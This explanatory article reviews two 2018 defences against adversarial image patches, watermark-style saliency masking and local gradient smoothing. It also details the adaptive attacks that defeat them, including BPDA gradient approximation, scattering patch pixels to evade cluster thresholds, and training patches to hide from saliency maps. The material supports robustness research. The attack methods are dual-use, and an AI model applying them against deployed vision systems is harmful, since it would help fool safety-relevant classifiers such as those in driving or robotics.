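# Digital watermarking and local gradient smoothing as defences against adversarial patches, and how adaptive attacks defeated them

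## Adversarial patches and attackers who know the defence

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker fills with pixels chosen to make a computer vision model err. The attacker can print the patch as a sticker and place it beside an object, or paste it into a digital picture. Two defences from 2018 tried to find the patch and erase it before the model made its prediction. Hayes, in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, mapped the pixels that most influence the model's output and masked dense clusters of them. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, darkened areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Both defences did well against attackers who ignored them but badly once attackers took them into account.

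The first defence is called "digital watermarking" (DW) because Hayes likens the patch to a watermark that the attacker adds to the image and the defender must remove. The defence does not embed a watermark, and it is unrelated to watermarking AI-generated images.

### A patch in place of faint noise

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, x, and returns a probability for each label it has learned. Most research on fooling classifiers concerns changes too faint for a person to notice. The attacker adds a little noise δ to every pixel, so that x' = x + δ, and changes no pixel by more than a limit ε. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, mostly use a limit of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels out of 256. Noise this faint can change the predicted label.

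A patch attack spends its budget differently:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here m is a mask the size of the image, equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The attacker's pixels are p, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacker's pixels replace the original ones where m is 1, and the rest of the image stays the same. Inside the patch, the attacker may choose any value that a pixel can hold.

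Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) argue in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that patch attacks model physical attacks better than attacks that alter every pixel, because someone with a sticker or paint can change part of an object but cannot adjust every pixel that a camera records. Their attacker picks a location from a permitted set and fills a square of fixed size. The attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged, so the patch can take any shape that fits inside it.

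People can see a patch, which is a drawback for attackers. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) responded that many systems run with nobody checking each input, and that a passer-by may mistake a patch for art. They also warned that defences built to withstand faint noise might not withstand a large change in one place, which is why researchers developed defences specifically for patches.

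Researchers still use the same threat model for much newer systems. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists printed patches as a major concern for driving systems that combine cameras with language models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) considers attacks on a robot that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The attacker tries to steer the robot towards a chosen action by placing one printed patch in its field of view, and may not tamper with the instructions or the model.

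### Loss gradients and iterative attacks

Attackers find good values for p using a loss and its gradient, which developers also use to train models. A loss measures how wrong a model's output is. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, which is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls. The loss gradient for a picture has one entry per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss, whereas developers train a model by adjusting its weights to lower the loss.

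The cheapest version takes a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step many times at a smaller size:

x(n+1) = clip( x(n) + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x(n), y)) )

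J is the loss, y the correct label and α the step size, set to one brightness level out of 255. Clipping returns any pixel that has moved past its limit to that limit. Repeating small steps helps because a gradient describes only pictures close to the current one, and the attacker computes a new gradient after each step. Later papers call this the iterative fast gradient sign method, or IFGSM. To build a patch with it, the attacker updates only the pixels where m is 1 and clips them only to the valid brightness range.

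An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong label and lowers the loss for it instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Many other optimisers exist, but Athalye and colleagues consider the choice among them far less important than using an iterative method.

### Adversarial Patch and LaVAN

The two defences of 2018 answered two specific attacks. Brown and colleagues wanted one patch that would work on any scene, so that an attacker could design it once and let others print it. They write A(p, x, l, t) for the image x with patch p pasted at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and they look for

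p̂ = argmax over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants and E is an average over random images, locations and transformations. In practice each training step draws fresh images, drops the patch at random places, sizes and angles, and nudges its pixels towards the target label. A pattern that depends on one background or one camera angle does not survive this treatment.

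They trained patches jointly on five classifiers of everyday photographs, and also on four of the five, keeping the last for testing. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When a printed sticker was placed on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99 per cent confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same size as the patch, worked much less well. Patches this general have to cover more of the image. Hayes, who rebuilt the attack, reports that over 90 per cent of images take the attacker's label when the patch covers 10 per cent of the image.

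In *LaVAN* ("localized and visible adversarial noise"), Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) set aside printed patches and studied how small a patch could be. In the basic attack, the attacker fits the patch to one image and one position, both raising the model's score for the target label and lowering its score for the original label. The paper's update rule has a minus sign that would do the reverse, but the stated objective makes the intention clear. The patches measured 42 by 42 pixels in images of 299 by 299, about 2 per cent of the area, and sat near the corners, where they were least likely to cover the main object.

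Against Inception v3, a strong classifier at the time, 79 per cent of the attempts produced the target label with at least 90 per cent confidence. The model ranked the target label first, at any confidence, in 91 per cent of attempts, and it stopped giving the original label in 98 per cent. Comparisons with later figures should account for two limitations of the patches. They contained values outside the range of real pixels, so no screen or printer could have shown them, and shifting a patch by a single pixel brought the original label back.

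Karmon and colleagues also trained patches over random images and positions, much as Brown and colleagues had done. With pixel values kept in the valid range, these patches made the target the top label in 74.1 per cent of cases, but with 90 per cent confidence in only 28.3 per cent.

Brown and colleagues and Karmon and colleagues disagreed about why patches work. Brown and colleagues held that a classifier has to identify the most salient item in a scene, and that a patch works because it is far more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by adjusting whole patched images step by step to undo the misclassification, then recording where the changes were concentrated. The square with the most concentrated changes overlapped the patch in at most 5.4 per cent of cases, and in under 1 per cent in most of their settings. If this result held for every way of measuring influence,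 the watermarking defence would have little to find when it looked for the patch in a saliency map (a map of how strongly each pixel influences the output). However, Hayes computed the map by another method and did observe dense clusters around the patch.

### Image gradients and loss gradients

The word "gradient" has two meanings in this literature, and the two defences rely on different ones. An image gradient measures how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Naseer and colleagues compute its size at each point as

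‖∇x‖ = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions. It is a property of the picture alone. A clear sky has an image gradient near zero, and the edge of a roof against that sky has a large one, whatever model later processes the photograph.

A loss gradient depends on a model. It describes how the output would change if a pixel changed, and it can be large even in a flat area of sky. The saliency map in Hayes's watermarking defence is similar. It traces the score of the predicted label back to the pixels by guided backpropagation, a variant of the loss gradient calculation that also drops negative signals as it works back through the network. Gradient smoothing, the method of Naseer and colleagues, uses only image gradients, which measure contrast between neighbouring pixels. An attacker therefore has to hide visible contrast from gradient smoothing and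 concentrated influence on the output from the watermarking defence.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model sets out the attacker's goal, powers and knowledge. An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights and can compute loss gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Separately, attackers differ in how much they know about the defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes between a zero-knowledge attacker, who does not suspect that a defence exists; a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the scheme but not its trained parameters; and a perfect-knowledge attacker, who knows both.

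When a defence g processes a picture x before it reaches the classifier f, the protected system computes f(g(x)). In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker optimises a patch against f and then tries it on f(g(x)). In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs and optimises the patch with g in place. An attack with white-box access to the classifier is not necessarily adaptive. Naseer and colleagues describe all their attacks as white-box, but in their main comparisons they made the patches on the bare classifier and applied the defences afterwards.

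The standard argument for assuming that an attacker knows the defence comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in the nineteenth century that a cipher should remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract it. Hayes treats the settings of the watermarking defence, such as the minimum size of cluster it masks, as the equivalent of a key. A fixed threshold is a doubtful key, because an attacker who can run many pictures through the system can look for the cluster size at which masking begins.

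Carlini and colleagues argue that robustness against an attacker with full knowledge carries over to attackers who know less, but not the reverse. Testing against full knowledge is therefore useful even though a real attacker with a sticker may rarely have the weights of the system under attack, let alone the code of its defence. They call a test against unaware attackers a bare minimum that in no way suggests a defence will withstand later attacks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that white-box testing permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement. Results against unaware attackers may still be correct, but they establish less than most readers of a defence paper want to know.

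### Obfuscated gradients and BPDA

An attacker who knows the defence and optimises against it may still fail because the defence leaves the attack without a useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, so that a pixel with the value 0.52 reaches the classifier as 0.5. If the attacker brightens the pixel to 0.53, the classifier still receives 0.5 and the loss does not change. The slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps between tenths. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole system is the slope of the classifier times the slope of the rounding, so it is also zero almost everywhere. IFGSM moves each pixel according to the sign of this slope, so it leaves the image unchanged. Yet a damaging input may be very close, because any value just above 0.55 reaches the classifier as 0.6.

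Athalye and colleagues say a defence has obfuscated gradients when it leaves the attacker with absent or useless loss gradients, even though adversarial inputs still exist. They found three forms. Steps such as rounding shatter the gradient, so that it is missing or incorrect. Randomised defences give a different gradient on every run, which an attacker can overcome by averaging over many runs. Long chains of computation make the gradient vanish or explode, and a change of variables can help the attacker avoid this.

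Their remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the defence exactly as it is in the forward direction. For the backward calculation the attacker replaces it with a smooth stand-in that behaves roughly alike. When a defence returns something close to its input, so that g(x) ≈ x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose slope is 1:

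∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

The pixel in the earlier example has a brightness of 0.52. The attacker rounds it to 0.5, runs the classifier there and finds, say, that the loss rises by 2 for each unit of brightness. The attacker treats the slope of the rounding as 1, which leaves the estimate at 2, and brightens the pixel by 0.02 to 0.54. The defence still rounds this to 0.5, so the loss doesn't change. The next step brings the pixel to 0.56, which the defence rounds to 0.6, and the loss rises by about 0.2.

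BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because individual steps can be wrong. The stand-in must also replace the defence only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack either failed or became many times weaker, because the attacker was then optimising against a different system from the one under attack. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a software library in which wrapping a defence with an identity stand-in takes only one line of code.

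Athalye and colleagues tried their techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attack without offering a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the techniques defeated six of those completely and one partially. The paper also lists warning signs, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attacker without gradients doing better than one who has them. Another is an attack that fails on some images even with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack must be faulty, because an attacker who may replace the whole picture can always succeed.

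The identity approximation used in BPDA, g(x) ≈ x, can break down for defences that locate and erase a patch. Inside a region that the defence has blacked out, g(x) is black whatever x was, so the approximation fails where the attacker is working. A BPDA attack on such a defence may therefore fail because the defence is strong or because the approximation is poor.

### Measures, and one misleading name

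Reports on patch defences use five measures.

| Measure | Definition | Names in the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of unattacked images that the model labels correctly | |
| Robust accuracy | Share of images that the model still labels correctly under a stated attack | "Adversarial accuracy" in Chiang and colleagues |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the wanted error | "Adversarial accuracy" in Hayes |
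| Repair rate | Share of successful adversarial images that a defence restores to the right label | "Reconstructed accuracy" in Hayes; "destruction rate" in Kurakin and colleagues |
| Certified accuracy | Share of images for which a proof shows that no patch within a stated set changes the correct label | |

Suppose that a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attacker makes it mislabel 76 of those 80. The attack success rate is 95 per cent and robust accuracy is 4 per cent. A defence then restores the correct label for 57 of the 76, a repair rate of 75 per cent. If the other 4 images are still labelled correctly, robust accuracy under this attack rises to 61 per cent. The defence may also cause the model to mislabel 10 of the original 80 images when there is no attack, which lowers clean accuracy to 70 per cent. The repair rate does not measure this loss.

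Robust accuracy in the strict sense refers to the worst patch that the threat model allows. Chiang and colleagues write it as

E[ min over p and l of 1{ f(A(x, p, l)) = y } ]

where the term in braces counts 1 if the model still gives the correct label y and 0 if it does not. Nobody can compute that minimum exactly for a large network. An actual attack finds some patch, perhaps not the worst, so the accuracy it leaves standing is an upper bound on the true figure, and with a weak attack the bound can be very loose. Certified accuracy bounds the same quantity from below.

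The term "adversarial accuracy" has opposite meanings in different papers. Hayes's tables use it for the attacker's success rate, so 0.995 is a very poor result for the model, whereas Chiang and colleagues, and much of the later literature, use it for the model's accuracy under attack. Chiang and colleagues also apply the term to a different measure from Hayes's paper. Hayes reports a reconstructed accuracy of 63 per cent against untargeted patches covering 2 per cent of the image, and they restate it as an adversarial accuracy of 63 per cent. The two measures nearly coincide in this case because the attack had succeeded on 99.5 per cent of the images, but they could differ widely for an attack that succeeded only half the time.

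## The watermarking defence and its author's own bypass

By early 2018, attackers had defeated many defences that tried to remove faint noise from images. Hayes argued that cleaning might still work against patches, because a patch occupies only one region and gives a much stronger signal than noise spread over the whole picture. A logo stamped across a photograph has the same properties, and removing it means finding the affected pixels and filling them in from their surroundings, which is called inpainting in image restoration.

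A defender can settle for less than a restorer. If x is the clean image, x' the patched one, f the classifier and g the defence, the aim is

argmax f(g(x')) = argmax f(x)

After the defence removes a patch, the classifier should give the image the same label it would have given without the patch. A smudge where the patch was does no harm if the label is restored. The defence should also leave the labels of clean images unchanged, which turned out to be harder.

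### Repair when the location is known

In the simpler, "non-blind" version, the defender already knows which pixels the patch covers. Hayes filled them in with a fast algorithm from Telea (2004), in *An Image Inpainting Technique Based on the Fast Marching Method*. The algorithm starts at the edge of the missing region and works inwards, estimating each missing pixel u from the known pixels v near it:

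I(u) = Σ w(u,v) [ I(v) + ∇I(v)·(u − v) ] / Σ w(u,v)

I is brightness, ∇I is the image gradient and w is a weight that favours close neighbours. If a known pixel has a brightness of 0.60 and the picture brightens by 0.02 per pixel towards the right, the estimate from that pixel for a missing neighbour on its right is 0.62. The algorithm takes the weighted average of these estimates, treats the filled pixel as known and continues to the next missing pixel.

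Telea warns that the method blurs regions thicker than 10 to 15 pixels. A square patch covering 2 per cent of a 224 by 224 image is already about 32 pixels wide, and one covering 25 per cent is 112, so the repairs are rough, but they were often good enough for a classifier. Hayes tested on 400 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. For the classifier VGG-19, the repair rate against untargeted LaVAN patches was 99.0 per cent when they covered 2 per cent of the image and 68.5 per cent when they covered 25 per cent. Each repair took 6 to 30 milliseconds.

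Inpainting discards everything inside the patch, so the attacker's choice of pixels has no effect on the result. When the patch covered 25 per cent of the image, all three versions of LaVAN that Hayes tried fooled VGG-19 every time, and the repair rate was the same for each, at 68.5 per cent. An attacker who knew about this defence could gain only by moving the patch, for instance onto the object.

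Naseer and colleagues object that the non-blind scenario is unlikely, because the patch is no longer a threat once the defender knows where it is. The non-blind figures are still useful as a rough upper limit on how well the defence could work if it always found the patch.

### Finding the patch

The "blind" version receives only the image and has to find the patch itself. It first runs the classifier and takes the predicted label, which is wrong under attack. It then computes a saliency map for that label using guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced to visualise what image networks learn.

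Guided backpropagation changes how the ordinary gradient calculation treats ReLUs, units in many networks that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In the ordinary calculation, a signal travelling back from the output stops at any ReLU whose forward input was negative. Guided backpropagation also stops the signal when the signal itself is negative. Suppose three ReLUs had forward inputs of 3, −1 and 2, and receive backward signals of 5, 4 and −6. The ordinary calculation passes on 5, 0 and −6, and the guided one passes on 5, 0 and 0. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), this leaves fewer pixels with high scores and makes the map slightly sharper, which suits a defence that looks for clusters.

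The next step turns the map into black and white by setting every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold μ to 1 and the rest to 0.

The influential pixels inside a patch rarely form a solid block, so the defence fills the gaps by dilation followed by erosion. Dilation grows every region of 1s using a square of 2 by 2 pixels, and erosion shrinks the regions using the same square. Gaps that dilation closes stay closed, while the outer edges return to roughly where they were. An isolated pixel grows and then shrinks back to a single pixel.

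The defence then measures each connected region and sets to 0 any region with an area below a second threshold, φ. It fills gaps once more in what remains. Call the result c, with 1s over the suspected patch. The image that goes to the classifier is

x'' = x' ⊙ (1 − c)

so the suspected patch turns black. Unlike the non-blind version, the blind one makes no attempt to repaint the area.

This account follows the text of Hayes's paper because the printed pseudocode contains mistakes. Its threshold step gives influential pixels the value 0 instead of 1, so the last step would black out everything except the suspected patch. A footnote swaps the names of erosion and dilation, but the formulas beside them give the order described here, which fits the stated purpose of removing small holes. The pseudocode also repeats the pair of operations n times, but a second identical pass changes nothing.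 Hayes presumably intended n dilations followed by n erosions, which would fill gaps up to n pixels wide.

### The assumption about clusters

The blind defence relies on a difference Hayes found between the saliency maps of patched and natural images. Maps of patched images generally have very dense clusters around the patch, because this small area determines the label almost by itself. In natural images the influential pixels are more spread out, and in most ImageNet photographs they form thin, continuous regions.

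Measurements with a different kind of map support the first half of this. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) placed ordinary targeted patches in the corner of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and computed heat maps with Grad-CAM, which uses the activity of a late network layer and gives a coarser picture. The patches covered 8.2 per cent of the image but accounted for 76.26 per cent of the heat. Karmon and colleagues had found almost no overlap between patches and the most influential square, so a patch's measured influence depends heavily on the method used.

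Guided backpropagation is a questionable choice for this purpose. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change completely. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

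The watermarking defence may therefore find patches partly because they have many sharp edges, regardless of how much they influence the label. If so, it would be more like gradient smoothing than its description suggests. This would also help explain its errors on clean images, since fur, foliage and lettering have many edges too. However, Adebayo and colleagues did not study patches, and none of these papers reports rerunning the defence with a better saliency map.

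### Results on VGG-19

Hayes tested the blind version only on VGG-19, using attacks that were not designed to bypass the defence. The targeted attacks had to reach the chosen label with at least 90 per cent confidence. The table gives repair rates.

| Patch size (share of image) | Location given, targeted LaVAN | Blind, targeted LaVAN | Blind, untargeted LaVAN | Blind, Adversarial Patch ("toaster") |
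|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 63.0% | 95.9% |
| 5% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 40.3% | 76.1% |
| 10% | 88.0% | 67.2% | 30.1% | 53.8% |
| 25% | 68.5% | 15.3% | 13.6% | 9.0% |

Against small targeted LaVAN patches, the blind defence did about as well as the non-blind version, which is given the patch's location, so finding the patch was not the difficulty. When patches covered 25 per cent of the image, the non-blind version lost about 30 points because so much of the scene was hidden, and the blind version lost another 53. Hayes does not break down this further loss. Part of it may come from leaving a large black square in the picture instead of a smooth fill, and part from the map, because a large patch can spread its influence over many pixels and leave gaps too wide for the clean-up to close.

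The defence had more trouble repairing images altered by the untargeted attack, which is also the easier attack to carry out. Hayes attributes this to how early the attack stops. It aimed for the label that the classifier already ranked second and ended as soon as that label ranked first, so the patch produced a weaker signal than the defence relies on.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog 60 per cent for "Labrador" and 30 per cent for "golden retriever". The patch only has to make "golden retriever" score higher than "Labrador". When the defence traces the "golden retriever" score back to the pixels, much of the support still comes from the dog, so the patch may fall below the threshold. If the attacker wants "toaster" with 90 per cent confidence, the patch has to supply nearly all the evidence because the dog contributes little. Subramanya and colleagues found the same difference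 using Grad-CAM, with untargeted patches drawing 50.87 per cent of the heat and targeted patches 76.26 per cent.

But images hit by stronger attacks were not always easier to repair. When Hayes raised the required confidence of the targeted LaVAN attack from 90 to 99 per cent, the repair rate fell slightly at every patch size, for example from 98.0 to 93.5 per cent for the smallest. The comparison is loose, because fewer attacks reached the higher confidence and the two rates therefore cover different sets of images.

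Even when made without knowledge of the defence, the smallest untargeted patches still caused an error on about 37 per cent of all images with the defence in place, because they had nearly always worked without it. The smallest targeted patches fooled the classifier on 71.1 per cent of images without the defence and 1.4 per cent with it.

### The cost on clean images

The non-blind version has no effect on a clean image, since there is no patch location to fill in. The blind version always computes a saliency map and removes part of any image in which it finds a large enough cluster. Hayes reports that the blind version misclassifies 12 per cent of clean images and that VGG-19's accuracy falls from 74.2 to 65.4 per cent. That is a fall of 8.8 percentage points, so the 12 per cent appears to be a share of the images that VGG-19 labelled correctly without the defence. Chiang and colleagues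 restate it as a 12 per cent drop in accuracy, which is true only relative to the original accuracy. Hayes compares the defended model's accuracy with that of VGG-11, a version of the network with 11 layers instead of 19.

Naseer and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy when they ran the blind defence with the Inception v3 classifier on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They placed LaVAN patches at random along the image borders.

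| Inception v3 | No patch | Patch of about 2% | Patch of about 3% | Patch of about 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.61% | 11.00% | 2.79% | 0.78% |
| Blind watermarking defence | 52.77% | 67.70% | 66.19% | 64.57% |

The defended classifier was about 15 points more accurate on images with a small patch than on images with none. Naseer and colleagues explain that when an image has no patch, the saliency map highlights the object the classifier has recognised, so the defence damages that object and lowers accuracy. Their explanation also accounts for the higher accuracy under attack, because a patch at the border draws the saliency away from the object, and the defence then blacks out part of the border and leaves the object visible.

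This result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that influential pixels in natural images are reliably too sparse to form a cluster, since the defence would then leave most clean images unchanged. The difference between the losses of 8.8 and 22.8 points may come from the classifier, the number of images (400 versus 50,000), or the settings of μ and φ, which balance missed patches against damage to objects.

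How much the cost matters depends on how common attacks are. If a share q of all images carries a 2 per cent patch, the defence raises overall accuracy on Inception v3 only when

52.77(1 − q) + 67.70q > 75.61(1 − q) + 11.00q

which requires q to be above about 0.29. Unless more than a quarter of the images contain a patch, the classifier makes fewer mistakes without the defence. An operator might still accept the loss where a successful attack would do far more damage than an ordinary mistake, but hardly for a system that sees patches once in a thousand images. And the calculation assumes attackers who do not respond to the defence.

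### Scattering the pixels

Hayes also considered an attacker who knows about the blind defence. According to Hayes, running the same targeted attack on the defended classifier does not work. As the patch gains influence, its cluster grows until it passes the area threshold and the defence blacks it out. Changes to the patch then no longer affect the output, so the attacker cannot tell which changes would help. In the experiments, this often happened well before the classifier assigned the image the target label.

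The successful attack avoids forming a cluster. The attacker chooses a bounding area and the share of the image's pixels to change, picks pixels at random inside the area, removes clumps among them, and then optimises the remaining pixels as in LaVAN. Hayes considered more careful ways of spacing the pixels but found random choice good enough. The paper calls the removal of clumps a morphological opening, but an opening normally deletes isolated pixels and keeps the clumps, so the stated purpose is a better guide to this step than the name.

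Hayes kept the defence's settings from this attacker, who estimated them by trial during the attack.

The panels below show why spacing matters. Each has nine influential pixels, marked #, within a larger blank area. Suppose the defence dilates and erodes once with a 2 by 2 square and ignores regions smaller than 6 pixels.

```
side by side       gaps of one        gaps of two

. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .      # . . # . . #
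. . . . . . .      . # . # . # .      . . . . . . .
. . # # # . .      . . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
. . # # # . .      . # . # . # .      # . . # . . #
. . # # # . .      . . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
. . . . . . .      . # . # . # .      . . . . . . .
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .      # . . # . . #
```

On the left, dilation turns the 3 by 3 block into a 4 by 4 block and erosion turns it back. Its area is 9, so the defence blacks it out. In the middle, dilation grows each pixel into a 2 by 2 square, and the squares meet to form a solid 6 by 6 block. Erosion trims this to 5 by 5, and the defence blacks out 25 pixels to remove nine. On the right, the 2 by 2 squares do not touch, and erosion shrinks each one back to a single pixel. Every region has an area of 1, so the defence discards them all as too small and all nine pixels reach the classifier.

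The attacker needs room for such gaps. If the right-hand pattern continues over a large area, one pixel in nine, or 11 per cent, is influential. An attacker who changes 2 per cent of the image's pixels within a bounding area that covers 5 per cent of the image has to fill 40 per cent of that area, so many of the pixels will touch. A bounding area of 10 per cent would be 20 per cent full, which is still too dense for gaps of two. One of 25 per cent would be only 8 per cent full, which leaves enough room. The real defence works on the saliency map, which need not match the changed pixels exactly, but Hayes's results show the same trend. The table compares these scattered pixels with ordinary LaVAN patches that fill the same share of the image. All the attacks are targeted at 90 per cent confidence on VGG-19.

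| Area available to the attacker | Filled patch: attack success | Filled patch: repair rate | Scattered 2% of pixels: attack success | Scattered 2% of pixels: repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71.1% | 98.0% | 71.1% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 82.7% | 93.4% | 70.8% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 96.8% | 67.2% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 99.5% | 15.3% | 74.1% | 29.9% |
| 100% | not tested | not tested | 80.5% | 4.6% |

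When the attacker could change pixels anywhere in the image, the attack succeeded more often than with a solid patch, and the defence repaired fewer than one in twenty of the resulting errors. The attack caused an error that the defence failed to repair in about 77 per cent of all images, compared with 1.4 per cent for a solid patch that changed the same number of pixels.

### A broken defence or a different threat

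The strongest version of the bypass scatters pixels over the whole photograph, which puts it outside Hayes's threat model of an attacker who keeps to one small region. Hayes replies that this restriction was never very realistic for digital images. Someone who uploads a picture to an online classification service controls every pixel and, if they suspect such a defence, has no reason to stay inside a small square.

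The reply is convincing for uploaded files, but not for printed stickers, because someone with a sticker cannot change isolated pixels all over a scene that another person's camera records. For an attacker confined to a fixed region, the table shows little benefit from scattering. In a region covering 5 per cent of the image, scattered pixels lowered the repair rate by only about two points more than a filled patch did. In regions covering 10 or 25 per cent, the filled patch worked better on both measures, even though its maker had ignored the defence. Scattering did help attackers who wanted to change few pixels or could reach the whole image.

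Hayes suggested that a defender might look for the sparse noise that the scattered attack leaves, since the salient parts of natural photographs tend to be thin and continuous. The paper does not test this idea, and it would face the same difficulty as the original defence, because an attacker who knew about the new check could try to imitate the thin, continuous shapes.

The experiments left open whether a small solid patch designed with the defence in mind could defeat it. Hayes's introduction claims that an attacker who may change only a small subset of pixels cannot do this, on the evidence that the ordinary attack failed against the defended classifier. That failure is a case of obfuscated gradients, so a successful patch may still exist. Hayes cites the paper by Athalye and colleagues but reports no attack with BPDA. Chiang and colleagues later used BPDA with confined patches and cut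 the defended classifier's accuracy to 13 per cent or less.

There was evidence against the claim by the end of 2018. Subramanya and colleagues trained confined patches to do two things at once, adding a penalty for heat inside the patch to the usual loss:

loss for the target label + λ · (heat inside the patch ÷ heat in the whole image)

The number λ sets the penalty's weight. The patches' share of the Grad-CAM heat fell from 76.26 to 6.80 per cent, slightly less than their share of the image's area. They still produced the target label on 77.88 per cent of images, compared with 99.98 per cent for ordinary patches. On a second network, patches trained to hide from Grad-CAM also drew less heat in a map made by covering parts of the image in turn, 31.59 per cent instead of 80.44. The experiment shows that a small patch can control the label without standing out in every saliency map, and the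 watermarking defence depends on patches standing out in the one it uses. The experiment did not include guided backpropagation or the defence itself, so it does not show that these patches would have escaped the defence.

Researchers still use the defence as a baseline. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, tested it against a patch of curved lines worn on clothing, which stops models that interpret infrared images from recognising a person. The patch succeeded on 94.33 per cent of images without a defence, 45.33 per cent with the blind version and 24.67 per cent with the version given the patch's location. Some attacks may still succeed when the location is known because the patch lies on the person, so removing it also removes part of what the model has to recognise. Hu and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which means training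 the model on attacked images. This reduced the original patch's success rate to 15.33 per cent, but a patch re-optimised against the retrained model succeeded on 78.00 per cent of images. They did not report re-optimising the patch against the watermarking defence, so their figures for it apply only to an attacker who does not adapt.

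## Local gradients smoothing and its first adaptive test

Gradient smoothing, the other 2018 defence, looks for a patch by its contrast alone, without running the classifier. Naseer and colleagues observed that LaVAN and Adversarial Patch both fill a small area with sharp changes in brightness, which they describe as high-frequency noise. High-frequency means that brightness varies quickly across the picture, as it does in a photo of gravel.

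The defence assumes that patches contain concentrated high-frequency noise and that the classifier can do without the regions where such detail is dense. If both assumptions hold, a defender can suppress all these regions, including some that belong to the scene, and lose little accuracy. The first assumption may fail because the attacker can choose any pixels, including ones that vary smoothly.

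### How the defence darkens a patch

The defence first computes the size of the image gradient, ‖∇x‖, at every pixel and rescales it over the whole image:

g(x) = ( ‖∇x‖ − min ‖∇x‖ ) / ( max ‖∇x‖ − min ‖∇x‖ )

The flattest point in the picture gets a g of 0 and the sharpest gets 1.

A defender could darken every pixel in proportion to its g and stop there. Naseer and colleagues found that this removed too much structure from the rest of the image and lowered clean accuracy, so they added a step that picks out suspicious areas. The defence divides the map of g into blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, which overlap their neighbours by 5 pixels. It keeps the values in a block only if their mean exceeds a threshold γ:

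ĝ = g if the mean of g over the block is above γ, and ĝ = 0 otherwise

Naseer and colleagues set the threshold γ to 0.1 in all their experiments. A pixel in overlapping blocks can belong to one block that passes the threshold and another that fails. Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) state explicitly in *Detection Defenses* that one passing block is enough to mark the pixel as suspect.

The last step darkens the marked pixels:

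T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λ · ĝ(x))

The smoothing factor λ sets the strength of the defence. The method clips λ · ĝ to between 0 and 1 so that no pixel becomes negative.

At λ = 2.3, the strongest setting in the paper, a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and a g of 0.3 in a block that passed the threshold drops to 0.8 × (1 − 2.3 × 0.3) = 0.248. Any pixel in such a block with a g above about 0.435 turns black, because 2.3 × 0.435 ≈ 1. A block with a mean g of 0.09 stays unchanged, even if it contains a few very sharp pixels.

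The word "smoothing" is a little misleading, since the defence darkens pixels rather than blurring them. If two neighbouring pixels both have a brightness of 0.8 but have g values of 0.5 and 0.1, they become 0 and 0.616, which increases the contrast between them. The defence works on a noisy patch because most of the patch's pixels have a high g and turn black or nearly black together.

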